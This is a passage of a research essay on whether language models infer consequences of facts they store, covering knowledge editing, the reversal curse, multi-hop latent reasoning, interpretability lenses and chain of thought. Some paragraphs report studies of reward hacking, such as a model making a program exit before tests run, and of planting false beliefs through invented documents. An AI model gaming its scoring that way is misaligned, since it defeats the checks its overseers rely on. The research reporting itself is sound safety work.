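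The editing methods had average accuracies between 38 and 66 per cent. Models nearly always gave the new answer when a question used another name for the same person, but did much worse on logical consequences. With ROME, GPT-J got 53.8 per cent of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better than ROME, by an average of 29 points for a LLaMA model.

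*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used longer chains of facts. One example changes the creator of the film *WALL-E* to James Watt and moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. A model that knows Watt worked for the university should now answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered. After editing with ROME, GPT-J recalled 88.3 per cent of the edited facts, and it recalled every fact in 84.6 per cent of the chains. But it correctly answered only 7.4 per cent of the questions that required combining the facts in a chain, compared with 40.5 per cent before editing.

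If a fact is in a network's base whenever the network states it when asked, most of these premises were in GPT-J's base. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-J had the beliefs and lacked only the readiness to infer. There are at least three possible explanations, though:

- **Unusable storage.** The edit taught the model to complete certain sentences, but did not store the fact in a form that other computations can use.
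- **Unperformed inference.** The model stored the fact in a usable form but did not combine it with the others.
- **Outweighing.** The model stored the fact, but its older knowledge, for instance about Pixar, had more influence on the answer.

Some of the failures look like unperformed inference. When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-J write out its reasoning first, its score after ROME edits rose from 7.4 to 19.9 per cent. Writing out the reasoning did not help the unedited model, which scored 39.5 per cent with it and 40.5 without. But the edited model still got only about half as many right as the unedited one, so there must also be another cause.

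If an edit fails because old information outweighs the new fact, the model should often give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME, and found the old answer in only 20.5 to 27 per cent of them. In the rest, the model either avoided answering or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. A conflict between old and new information might also produce nonsense, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that many edits disrupted the model's knowledge without integrating the new fact.

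Both studies therefore show that a model can state a fact it has not properly absorbed. They are better evidence about stored belief than about readiness to infer, because it is unclear how often the model had usable premises.

The models in both studies are old, and there is little newer evidence on ripple effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the test of Cohen and colleagues on LLaDA and Dream, two models trained to fill in hidden words. On logical consequences, LLaDA scored 0.33 on nine edits and Dream scored 0.50 on eight, which are too few edits to show whether performance has improved.

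### A fact learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, planted facts in language models by training them further on short invented statements. Some statements put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The largest GPT-3 model then gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of these descriptions, but when given the name it produced the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time. For facts trained with the name first, it never produced the right name from the description, and it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set.

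This experiment rules out more explanations than the editing studies do. The people are invented, so no older knowledge about them could outweigh the new facts. GPT-3 models of every size reversed the statement almost perfectly when it was in the prompt, so the inference is not too hard for them. The remaining explanation seems to be that the model stored the fact in a way that lets only one half retrieve the other, so a question that starts from the wrong half leaves it with no premise to reason from. If the model had retrieved the premise but failed to finish the inference, the correct name would probably have been at least slightly more probable than a random one.

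In the reversal curse, a model has something like a stored belief when asked about a fact in one direction, but neither a belief nor a readiness to form one when asked in the other. Belief bases can similarly contain "p1 and p2" without "p2 and p1", and the reversal curse suggests that some networks also make distinctions this fine.

Berglund and colleagues suggest a possible cause, which is that training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A but not for being able to predict A from B later. They also point out that language models learn to predict what people write, so a model could in principle have inferred the reverse without outputting it.

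Berglund and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on real people is less conclusive. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these facts GPT-4's training text stated in both directions. The choice of question also matters, because swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always produce a statement that follows from the original, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes. A parent may have several children, for instance, so Berglund and colleagues allowed GPT-4 ten attempts.

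Later work has reduced the problem by changing the training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data and raised the score of a model with a billion weights on reversals from near zero to 50 per cent. Other researchers hide words throughout a sentence and train the model to restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models trained this way and found little sign of a shared representation that works in both directions. Their evidence fits better with a separate entry for each direction. If they are right, the training gave these models a second stored belief but did not make them better at inferring one from the other.

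### Conclusions drawn during training

During training, a network can also combine facts that no single document puts together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of distance and direction between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". One of the five was Paris, but no statement identified it, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from it. The trained models named the right city 56 per cent of the time when asked directly, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. They also gave the typical local food a 57 per cent probability when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

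In another task, each training example gave a single input and output of a simple arithmetic function, whose name was a random string of letters. After training, the models could write definitions, such as x + 14, for many of the functions.

The models could have drawn these conclusions either during training or when they read the question. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by putting up to 200 of the training statements in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, without letting it reason in writing. It essentially failed to identify the cities. A model that can't work out the city from statements in its prompt is unlikely to do so from statements it has to recall, so they conclude that the inference probably happened during training. On Audi's distinction, the model would then have a dispositional belief that City 50337 is Paris, not merely a disposition to form one.

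This argument is indirect. Training included roughly 5,000 statements about each place, far more than the prompt could hold. Training may also have stored only a position on the map, with the network taking the final step of naming Paris only when asked.

A plausible explanation for the contrast with the reversal curse is that treating City 50337 as Paris improves the prediction of thousands of distances at once, so training rewards it. Storing a fact in reverse improved none of the predictions that Berglund and colleagues trained on. Combining p1 to p4 likewise improves no prediction in the unchained version of the SmartVault story. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the effect they found was unreliable and that they built their datasets to produce it. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, so more capable models may draw more conclusions of this kind.

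### Beliefs planted with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a network can hold a planted fact. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using a persuasive prompt, an editing method called AlphaEdit, or 40,000 invented documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. For that fact, they asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and documents both produced answers consistent with most of the false facts, but AlphaEdit mostly did not.

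Only training on documents produced beliefs that survived a challenge. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and they had another model argue with it for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the false fact, but the model trained on documents usually kept it unless the fact was wildly implausible. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which is designed to reason before answering, sometimes recalled the usual advice to bake at 350°F and still chose 450°F.

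This is good evidence that the model has a stored belief in the planted fact, but weaker evidence that it is ready to draw inferences from it, because the documents describe a world in which the fact is true, including some of its implications. If a model estimates a high maintenance budget, it may have inferred this from the oven temperature, or the documents may have contained something similar.

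Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, avoid most of this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its fact, and then put a new false fact in the tag. The model had read no documents about the new fact, so it had to work out the consequences. When asked for estimates and causal implications, it used most kinds of new fact nearly as often as a model trained on documents about that fact, but it dropped them more easily when challenged. This shows that the model was ready to draw inferences from a fact it had never stored in its weights.

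In their headline result, the model's "belief rate" on simple questions rose from 0.09 to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. But an answer counts only if the model does not mention the prompt as its source, and before training it nearly always mentioned the prompt when it accepted the fact. Part of the rise therefore reflects a change in how the model talks about its source, and is little evidence of which consequences it can infer.

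Outweighing is clearest where a planted fact contradicts basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues' model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used this in physics problems, but when they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the same law, it correctly marked the law as false. On the dispositional account, this is a case of in-between belief. The example also shows that a missing consequence is not always a failure to infer because, as Slocum and colleagues note, it would be unclear under an inverse cube law whether the year should change in length or something else should keep it the same.

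Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, planted a belief that passed tests of this kind but did not have the expected effect on later learning. They studied reward hacking, which means exploiting faults in how a task is scored, such as making a program exit before any test can run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that the exploits are acceptable largely prevents the wider bad behavior, so Jose and Stastny tried to plant the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 documents.

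After reading the documents, the model approved of reward hacking and continued to do so in debate. But after it learned to reward hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not read the documents. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, an association new to the model, did affect what it learned later. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but that overriding an existing one is difficult. The experiment shows how shallow a stored belief can be, but it doesn't directly measure readiness to infer, because the missing effect was on training and not on an answer the model could have inferred.

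### A test for the three explanations

Suppose we train a language model on separate sets of documents about p1 to p4 and the rules c1 to c3, and none of the documents mentions that anyone has stolen the diamond. Suppose the model then fails to report the theft.

We should first put all seven premises in the original model's prompt and ask about the theft without allowing written reasoning. If the model fails, the inference is too hard for it to make in one step, and the way it stores facts may not be the problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) shows that this can happen with very easy questions. It describes models with up to 8 billion weights that were given three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. When a question required combining two of these statements, most models did no better than guessing, and the best were right about half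 the time.

Larger current models manage much longer chains. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off answered at least 94 per cent of questions up to three steps long when the facts were in the prompt. They answered only 37 to 64 per cent of two-step questions from memory, although they knew every fact involved. Such models could probably infer the theft if the premises were in the prompt.

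If the original model passes, three further checks on the trained model help to locate the fault:

| Explanation | Ask for each premise in several ways | Have the model write out the premises, then answer | Replace a famous diamond with an invented one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable storage | Fails for some questions | Still fails | Still fails |
| Unperformed inference | Succeeds | Succeeds | Still fails |
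| Outweighing | Usually succeeds | May still fail | Succeeds |

Because of the reversal curse, we should ask about each premise from both ends, such as where the cart took the insert and what arrived in the bay. A fact may also be usable at one step in a chain but not another. *DiscoLoop* (2026) cites a finding that models can use a fact as the second step only if they have seen it in that role during training. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore has a useful design. It tests edits to the first and second steps separately, and scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and their combination.

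The last column requires planting facts a second time. In one version, the stolen diamond is a famous one that the model already places in a museum, and in the other it is a stone nobody has heard of. If the model reports the theft of the unknown stone but not of the famous one, its prior knowledge that the famous diamond is in a museum has probably outweighed the planted facts.

Several causes can operate at once, so real results may not match any row exactly. The prompt comparison is also limited because putting seven premises in a prompt selects them from everything else the model knows, and selecting them may be the harder part. A model that passes can infer the theft once someone has chosen the premises, but it may still be unable to find them itself.

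## What a network infers within one forward pass

A correct answer to a question that takes two facts doesn't show whether the model combined them. A good model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. Researchers call each step a hop, and they call Texas the bridge entity because it is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. The question never mentions Texas.

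A model can also answer "Austin" without first identifying Texas. Its training text may have mentioned Dallas and Austin together so often that it learned to produce one after the other, or it may guess a well-known capital. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) tries to avoid such shortcuts by leaving out questions whose subject and answer might have occurred together in training. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) deletes part of each question and discards the question if the model still gets it right. A model that answers "Yoko Ono" when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have identified John Lennon first, but not if it gives the same answer without the words "the performer of".

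A more direct test is to look for the bridge inside the network. The experimenter checks whether activations in the middle layers represent Texas, then replaces that representation with one of California and lets the forward pass continue. If the model now answers "Sacramento", although the question still mentions Dallas, its answer depended on which state it had inferred.

### Replacing Texas with California

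Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A single number in a network's activations usually has several unrelated roles, so they trained an approximate copy of the network built from 30 million "features", many of which are active for one recognisable idea. They traced which features influenced which and found a chain from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

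The researchers then checked the chain in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The model then named the capitals of other states. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question asked about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so an answer can depend on both an inference and an association. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The Dallas result therefore establishes that a network can make such an inference in one pass, but gives little evidence of how often networks do.

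Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, 2024) had earlier looked for both hops in the open LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 questions. To test the first hop, they changed "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" in a question about the singer's mother, and checked whether the activations then pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder. They did in about 70 per cent of cases. To test the second, they shifted the activations towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when the question names him. It did in about 60 per cent of cases.

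Both effects occurred together about 40 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent for each hop and 25 per cent for both, so the evidence is modest on average. It was much stronger for some kinds of question, such as those that ask for the anthem of a country identified by its president. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues looked for one route at one layer at a time, so they say their figures may be a lower bound.

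### When the bridge arrives too late

Biran and colleagues' results help explain why the second hop is harder. They tested six open models on questions that combine two facts. To check whether a model had found the bridge, they copied its activations at the end of a phrase such as "the performer of 'Imagine'" into a different prompt that leads the model to describe whatever they represent. If the model described John Lennon, they counted the bridge as found.

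The researchers found the bridge (the intermediate answer) in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last word of the question. In a LLaMA 2 model with 40 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8 on average and the final answer at layer 17.

The most useful cases are those in which a model knew both facts separately but got the combined question wrong. The bridge often appeared in the activations in these cases too. In LLaMA 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 12 on average, compared with layer 9 when the model answered correctly, though two of the six models had no such delay. Biran and colleagues suggest that in these failures, the bridge appears after the activations have passed through the layers that could look up the second fact.

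To test this, they took activations from a later layer and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run of the same question, so that the earlier layers could process them. This "back-patching" corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and on which word's activations they moved. However, they counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs, so some of the successes may be due to luck. The result suggests that the networks often had what they needed to finish the inference, but it doesn't prove that lateness caused every failure.

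Inference about the SmartVault theft could fail in the same way. Suppose a 12-layer network represents p1, p3 and p4 by layer 4. Its weights contain the rules c1 to c3, but each rule can act only on what earlier layers have worked out. Rule c1 is in layers 5 and 9, c2 is in layer 8, and c3 is in layer 11. The outcome depends on when the network works out p2, that the clamp holds the diamond to the insert.

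| Layer | Rule in that layer | If p2 is ready by layer 4 | If p2 is ready only at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | c1 | The diamond is in the bay | No conclusion, because p2 is missing |
| 8 | c2 | It is on the van | No conclusion, because the bay is missing |
| 9 | c1 again | Nothing new | The diamond is in the bay |
| 11 | c3 | Someone has stolen it | No conclusion, because the van is missing |

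In the last column, the network has three layers left after it infers that the diamond is in the bay, and it needs only two more steps. But none of those layers contains c2, so the network never infers that the diamond is on the van. Back-patching would fix this. If we copy the activations from layer 9 and insert them after layer 7 in a second run, layer 8 infers that the diamond is on the van and layer 11 infers the theft. A second copy of c2 in layer 10 would also work.

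This network has drawn one of the three conclusions, so it is somewhere between the computed and unchained versions of the story. A chain of inference can stop at any step, so asking whether a network "made the inference" can hide how many steps it completed.

### How a network gets a second copy

A network is likely to store a second copy of a fact or rule only if training has rewarded doing so. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small 8-layer transformers on invented facts connecting 2,000 entities. They included every individual fact and many of the two-step conclusions that follow from them in the training data, and held out other conclusions for testing.

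After about 14,000 training steps, a network had memorised over 99 per cent of its training data but had got at most 9.2 per cent of the unseen conclusions right. With about 50 times as much training, it got almost all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Wang and colleagues also set aside 5 per cent of the facts, which appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a two-step conclusion. The network never learned to combine these facts, even after 2 million training steps. The layers up to layer 5 looked up the first fact, and the layers above looked up the second. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of any fact used in the second step, and nothing in training required them to store a copy of facts that were never combined.

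The unusually long training may matter less than the choice of examples. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on 18 two-step conclusions for each individual fact, it got 96.7 per cent of the test conclusions right before it had finished memorising the training data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers that reuse the same weights in different layers can grok without forming a circuit that chains facts, and vice versa.

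This explanation makes the unchained predictor more plausible. If no sensor reading in training depended on both the cart's route and the clamp, training would not have favored storing information about clamps where it could be combined with information about the cart's route.

Larger models show a similar pattern with invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models could combine two of them if they wrote out their reasoning, but failed if they had to answer immediately. They could succeed without written reasoning when one fact was invented and they already knew the other.

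The success is strong evidence of a real inference, because the training text could not have contained the combined answer. The failure is harder to interpret. A familiar fact has probably appeared in many contexts, including as a step in longer chains, so the network may store it in more layers than a fact it has just learned. Fine-tuning on invented facts is also an unusual way to learn, so a model may fail to combine them for reasons that wouldn't affect its ordinary knowledge.

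### Two, three and four hops

Newer models do much better with facts they learned in their original training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and answer without writing any reasoning. One three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state that was number n to join the union, where n is the age at which Pushkin died. (He died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is goldenrod.)

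Greenblatt chose unrelated facts, so that the models were unlikely to have memorised the combination, and made sure that always guessing the commonest answer would score less than 5 per cent. These were some of the results:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Progress has not been steady, as Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. The Gemini scores are less certain because nobody outside Google can switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the start of its answer and marked as wrong any response that contained reasoning, but he notes a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

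The scores for Gemini and Opus 4 in the table come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 written after the question as "filler". Without filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46 per cent on two hops and 18 per cent on three. The numbers contain no information about the question, and they don't let the model take more steps in a row, since every token goes through the same layers. They may help by letting the model look up facts at more positions in parallel. If so, the model already had enough layers to answer the extra questions it got right with filler.

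Another of Greenblatt's tests suggests that recalling facts is a large part of the difficulty. He gave Opus 4.5 tables of every possible answer to each step, so that it only had to match entries. When he repeated the question and tables in the prompt, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop ones. *ImplicitHop* found a similar gap in performance between using facts given in the prompt and recalling them from memory.

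Combining facts is also easier when a model doesn't need one fact to find the other. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly added the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died in all 128 attempts. When asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Gemini answered correctly in 80 per cent of attempts with filler. Wang and colleagues' small networks similarly learned to compare set-aside facts, but not to chain them.

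Inferring the theft could be either kind of problem. A network with only c1 to c3 has to take the steps in order, but a network that has learned a single rule from p1, p2, p3 and p4 to "someone has stolen the diamond" can apply it in one step.

### Internal states that a model can put into words

In all these tests, the question indicates which facts the model needs to look up. The predictor in the SmartVault receives no question, so we also need to know what networks infer without one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer and each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how changes in that layer's activations affect the model's tendency to produce the token now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. For a particular input, the lens then ranks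 the words the model is disposed to produce, including words it never produces.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, using a random replacement of the same kind each time. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

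Replacing the bridge took effect about 17 per cent earlier than replacing the answer. The two should take effect at the same depth if replacing the pattern for "spider" changed the answer only because that pattern already contained some of the pattern for "8".

They also gave Opus 4.5 the three-step calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the list in order, followed by the answer, 49, in the last layers. Replacing activations confirmed that the calculation depended on these results at the depths where the lens showed them. This closely parallels the computed version of the theft, with 21 and 42 in place of the bay and the van.

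A model can represent a conclusion that plays no part in what it writes. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens as the model copied the word "crookedly". The computed predictor also represents a theft that is not needed for any of its forecasts. But Sonnet 4.5 did the calculation because it was told to, and something else would have to cause the predictor to infer the theft.

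There is some evidence that models draw conclusions nobody asked for. Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on ordinary documents and removed the ten most active J-lens patterns at each point, except those for the words it was about to output. Most next-word predictions changed little, but some changed when they depended on something the text had not stated, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Inferences like this help to predict the text, so training rewards them. The results are not evidence that a model works out consequences that would make no difference to its predictions.

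A model can also use a quantity that the lens does not reveal. When the model continued a passage with lines of roughly equal length, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires tracking the number of characters. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues instead asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens throughout the passage, and the same replacement changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

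For ELK, this means a network can have and use information that is not yet in a form it can report. A question can bring the information into that form, but only if the network receives the question before it processes the passage. A reporter that reads a forward pass after the predictor has finished can't supply the question beforehand, so it would have to find the line length in whatever form the network used.

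### Showing that a step took place

Showing that a network made an inference takes more than reading the conclusion in its activations. Wang and colleagues could read the bridge in their network before the network had learned to chain facts, but the bridge then had very little effect on the answer, which the network was probably recalling directly. The evidence is much better for Dallas, because replacing Texas with another state in the model's activations changed the answer to that state's capital. The question stayed the same, so the model must have been using its own conclusion about the state.

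This test works only if a later part of the network depends on the conclusion. In the computed version of the theft, an experimenter could replace "the diamond is in the bay" with "the diamond is in the vault", leave p1 to p4 unchanged, and check whether the network still represents the diamond as on the van.

The theft itself is harder to test for, since no forecast depends on it. A probe that appears to find the theft might itself be combining "the diamond is on the van" with p4. To check, the experimenter could disable the part of the network that seems to draw the final conclusion. If the probe then no longer detects the theft but can still read both premises, the network was probably combining them. If the probe still detects the theft, the probe may be combining them itself.

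Failing to find a conclusion in the activations is much weaker evidence that the network never drew it. When a model answered correctly, Biran and colleagues' method found the answer in the activations only 71 to 86 per cent of the time. The method therefore missed 14 to 29 per cent of answers that were certainly there, since the model went on to give them.

The J-lens detects single tokens, so it can miss an idea that takes several words to express. It also shows little in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could report or whether the lens can't read them. Its lists of tokens also don't show how ideas relate. If "diamond", "bay" and "van" all appear, the diamond could be on the van or still in the bay after the van has left.

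The network may also have reached the conclusion by a route the experimenter isn't looking for. A predictor that had learned a single rule for inferring the theft directly from p1–p4 would never represent the diamond as being in the bay or on the van. A search for those two steps would find nothing, even though the predictor had inferred the theft.

Similarly, a replacement can fail to change the answer because a shortcut still produces the old one, or because the experimenter changed only part of the network's representation of the bridge. The model may therefore have made the inference in some of the 30 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 in which the replacement did not work.

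Failure on a task that requires a conclusion is better evidence that a network hasn't drawn it. If a model has learned both facts but can't answer a question that combines them, it probably hasn't completed the chain, regardless of what a probe finds. The unchained predictor has no such task, and adding one, such as forecasting the diamond scanner, could itself prompt the inference.

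## What written reasoning adds to a single forward pass

A language model that reaches a conclusion too late in one forward pass can still use it by writing it down. In the 12-layer example, the layer that could infer that the diamond is on the van comes before the layer that works out that the diamond is in the bay. If that network is a language model and writes "the diamond is in the bay", the sentence enters the next pass at the bottom layer. Layer 8 can then infer that the diamond is on the van, and layer 11 can infer the theft. Writing the conclusion down makes it available to earlier layers, as back-patching does, but without an experimenter moving activations.

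### How many steps fit into one pass

Theorists study what a single forward pass can compute by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer does the extra work for a longer input in parallel. A single pass therefore corresponds to a circuit that gets wider but not deeper as the input grows.

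*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from an earlier result that a transformer that answers without first writing out its reasoning can solve only problems in the class TC0. These problems can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n. The gates are "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

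They then add written steps. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, where t may grow with n. Let CoT(t) be the problems that some transformer can solve after writing about t tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

if we ignore logarithmic factors on the right. So t tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can imitate t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of n, the transformer gains little. If it can grow as any polynomial in n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

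*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates. The gates are numbered so that each gate's inputs come before it, and the transformer writes their outputs in that order. Each pass only has to look up two earlier values and combine them, which takes few layers, and the written result is then available to the first layer on later passes. Writing T tokens therefore raises the limit on serial steps from one set by the network's depth to about T.

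Li and colleagues' main example of a serial problem is combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects, such as working out where each of five cups ends up after a series of shuffles. They trained small transformers on this problem. Without written steps, the networks mostly scored about 20 per cent, no better than guessing among five positions. Networks that wrote the arrangement after each shuffle could solve it. A third group learned to output all the intermediate arrangements but could not read them before answering, and also did not do well. The benefit therefore came from using the written steps, not just from the extra information in the training data.

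### What the theorems leave open

These results depend on idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, for instance, assumes a simplified form of attention (the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. The theorems also prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

The claim that a problem needs written steps usually rests on a conjecture as well. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Li and colleagues' argument about shuffles needs a similar assumption, but they prove without such an assumption that a transformer with a fixed number of bits of precision cannot tell in one pass whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd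 number of 1s. With written steps, such a transformer can keep a running record of whether the count so far is odd or even.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without any such conjecture, that more written steps make more problems solvable. For any reasonable budget t of at least n, and any positive ε, some problems can be solved with about t^(1+ε) tokens but not with about t. For example, raising the budget from n to n^1.01 makes new problems solvable.

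All of this concerns one fixed network given inputs of every length, so we can conclude little from it about a particular short problem. For example, we can reduce 1,000 shuffles to one in ten rounds by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A network with dozens of layers might be deep enough to do this. The conjectured impossibility applies only when the list of shuffles becomes too long for the network's depth.

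The same is true of the theft. Rules c1 to c3 are Horn clauses, meaning each has at most one part without a "not". Merrill and Sabharwal say that, assuming the usual conjecture, a single pass cannot decide in general whether a set of Horn clauses can all be true together. Long enough chains therefore need written steps, but the theft takes only three links.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between points that people can read, such as written tokens. They calculate that, at each model's maximum input length, this depth is at most 4,490 elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, for the smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models they examined, and at most 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds, and a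 useful inference takes many elementary operations, so we can't work out from them how many inferences a model can make between readable points.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that a related measure mostly follows the number of layers in open models and has grown slowly in recent years. Models' abilities without written reasoning seem to have grown faster. In December 2025, Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimated that, without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the maths problems that take people about 3.5 minutes, and that the length of problem models could solve at this rate was doubling every nine months. The human times were Opus 4.5's own estimates, so the figures are rough. But if depth is growing slowly in closed models too, much of the progress probably comes from models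 making better use of the layers they have.

### Extra tokens with nothing in them

Written reasoning lets a model do more computation and read its own intermediate results. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers that raised Gemini's multi-hop scores, provide only the extra computation.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that small transformers can learn to use filler tokens such as repeated dots. In one task, 3SUM, the network reads a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three add up to a multiple of ten in every position. The strings 05, 75 and 30 do, because 0 + 7 + 3 and 5 + 5 + 0 are both 10. Their four-layer network answered every question correctly with filler but failed without it, even after five times as much training.

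The dots help because each one gives the network another place to compute. The activations at one dot can hold the sum of one pair of strings, and the next layer can check whether any third string completes it. The network processes the dots in parallel, so filler adds width but not depth. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens still cannot solve anything outside TC0. It was also hard to train their networks to use filler. The training examples had to include written solutions that broke the problem into independent parts, and ordinary step-by-step solutions were not enough.

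At the time, commercial models such as GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. More recent ones benefit from it without special training. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition maths from 45 to 51 per cent, according to Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found larger gains in the open model DeepSeek V3, whose score on small systems of equations rose from 31 to 61 per cent.

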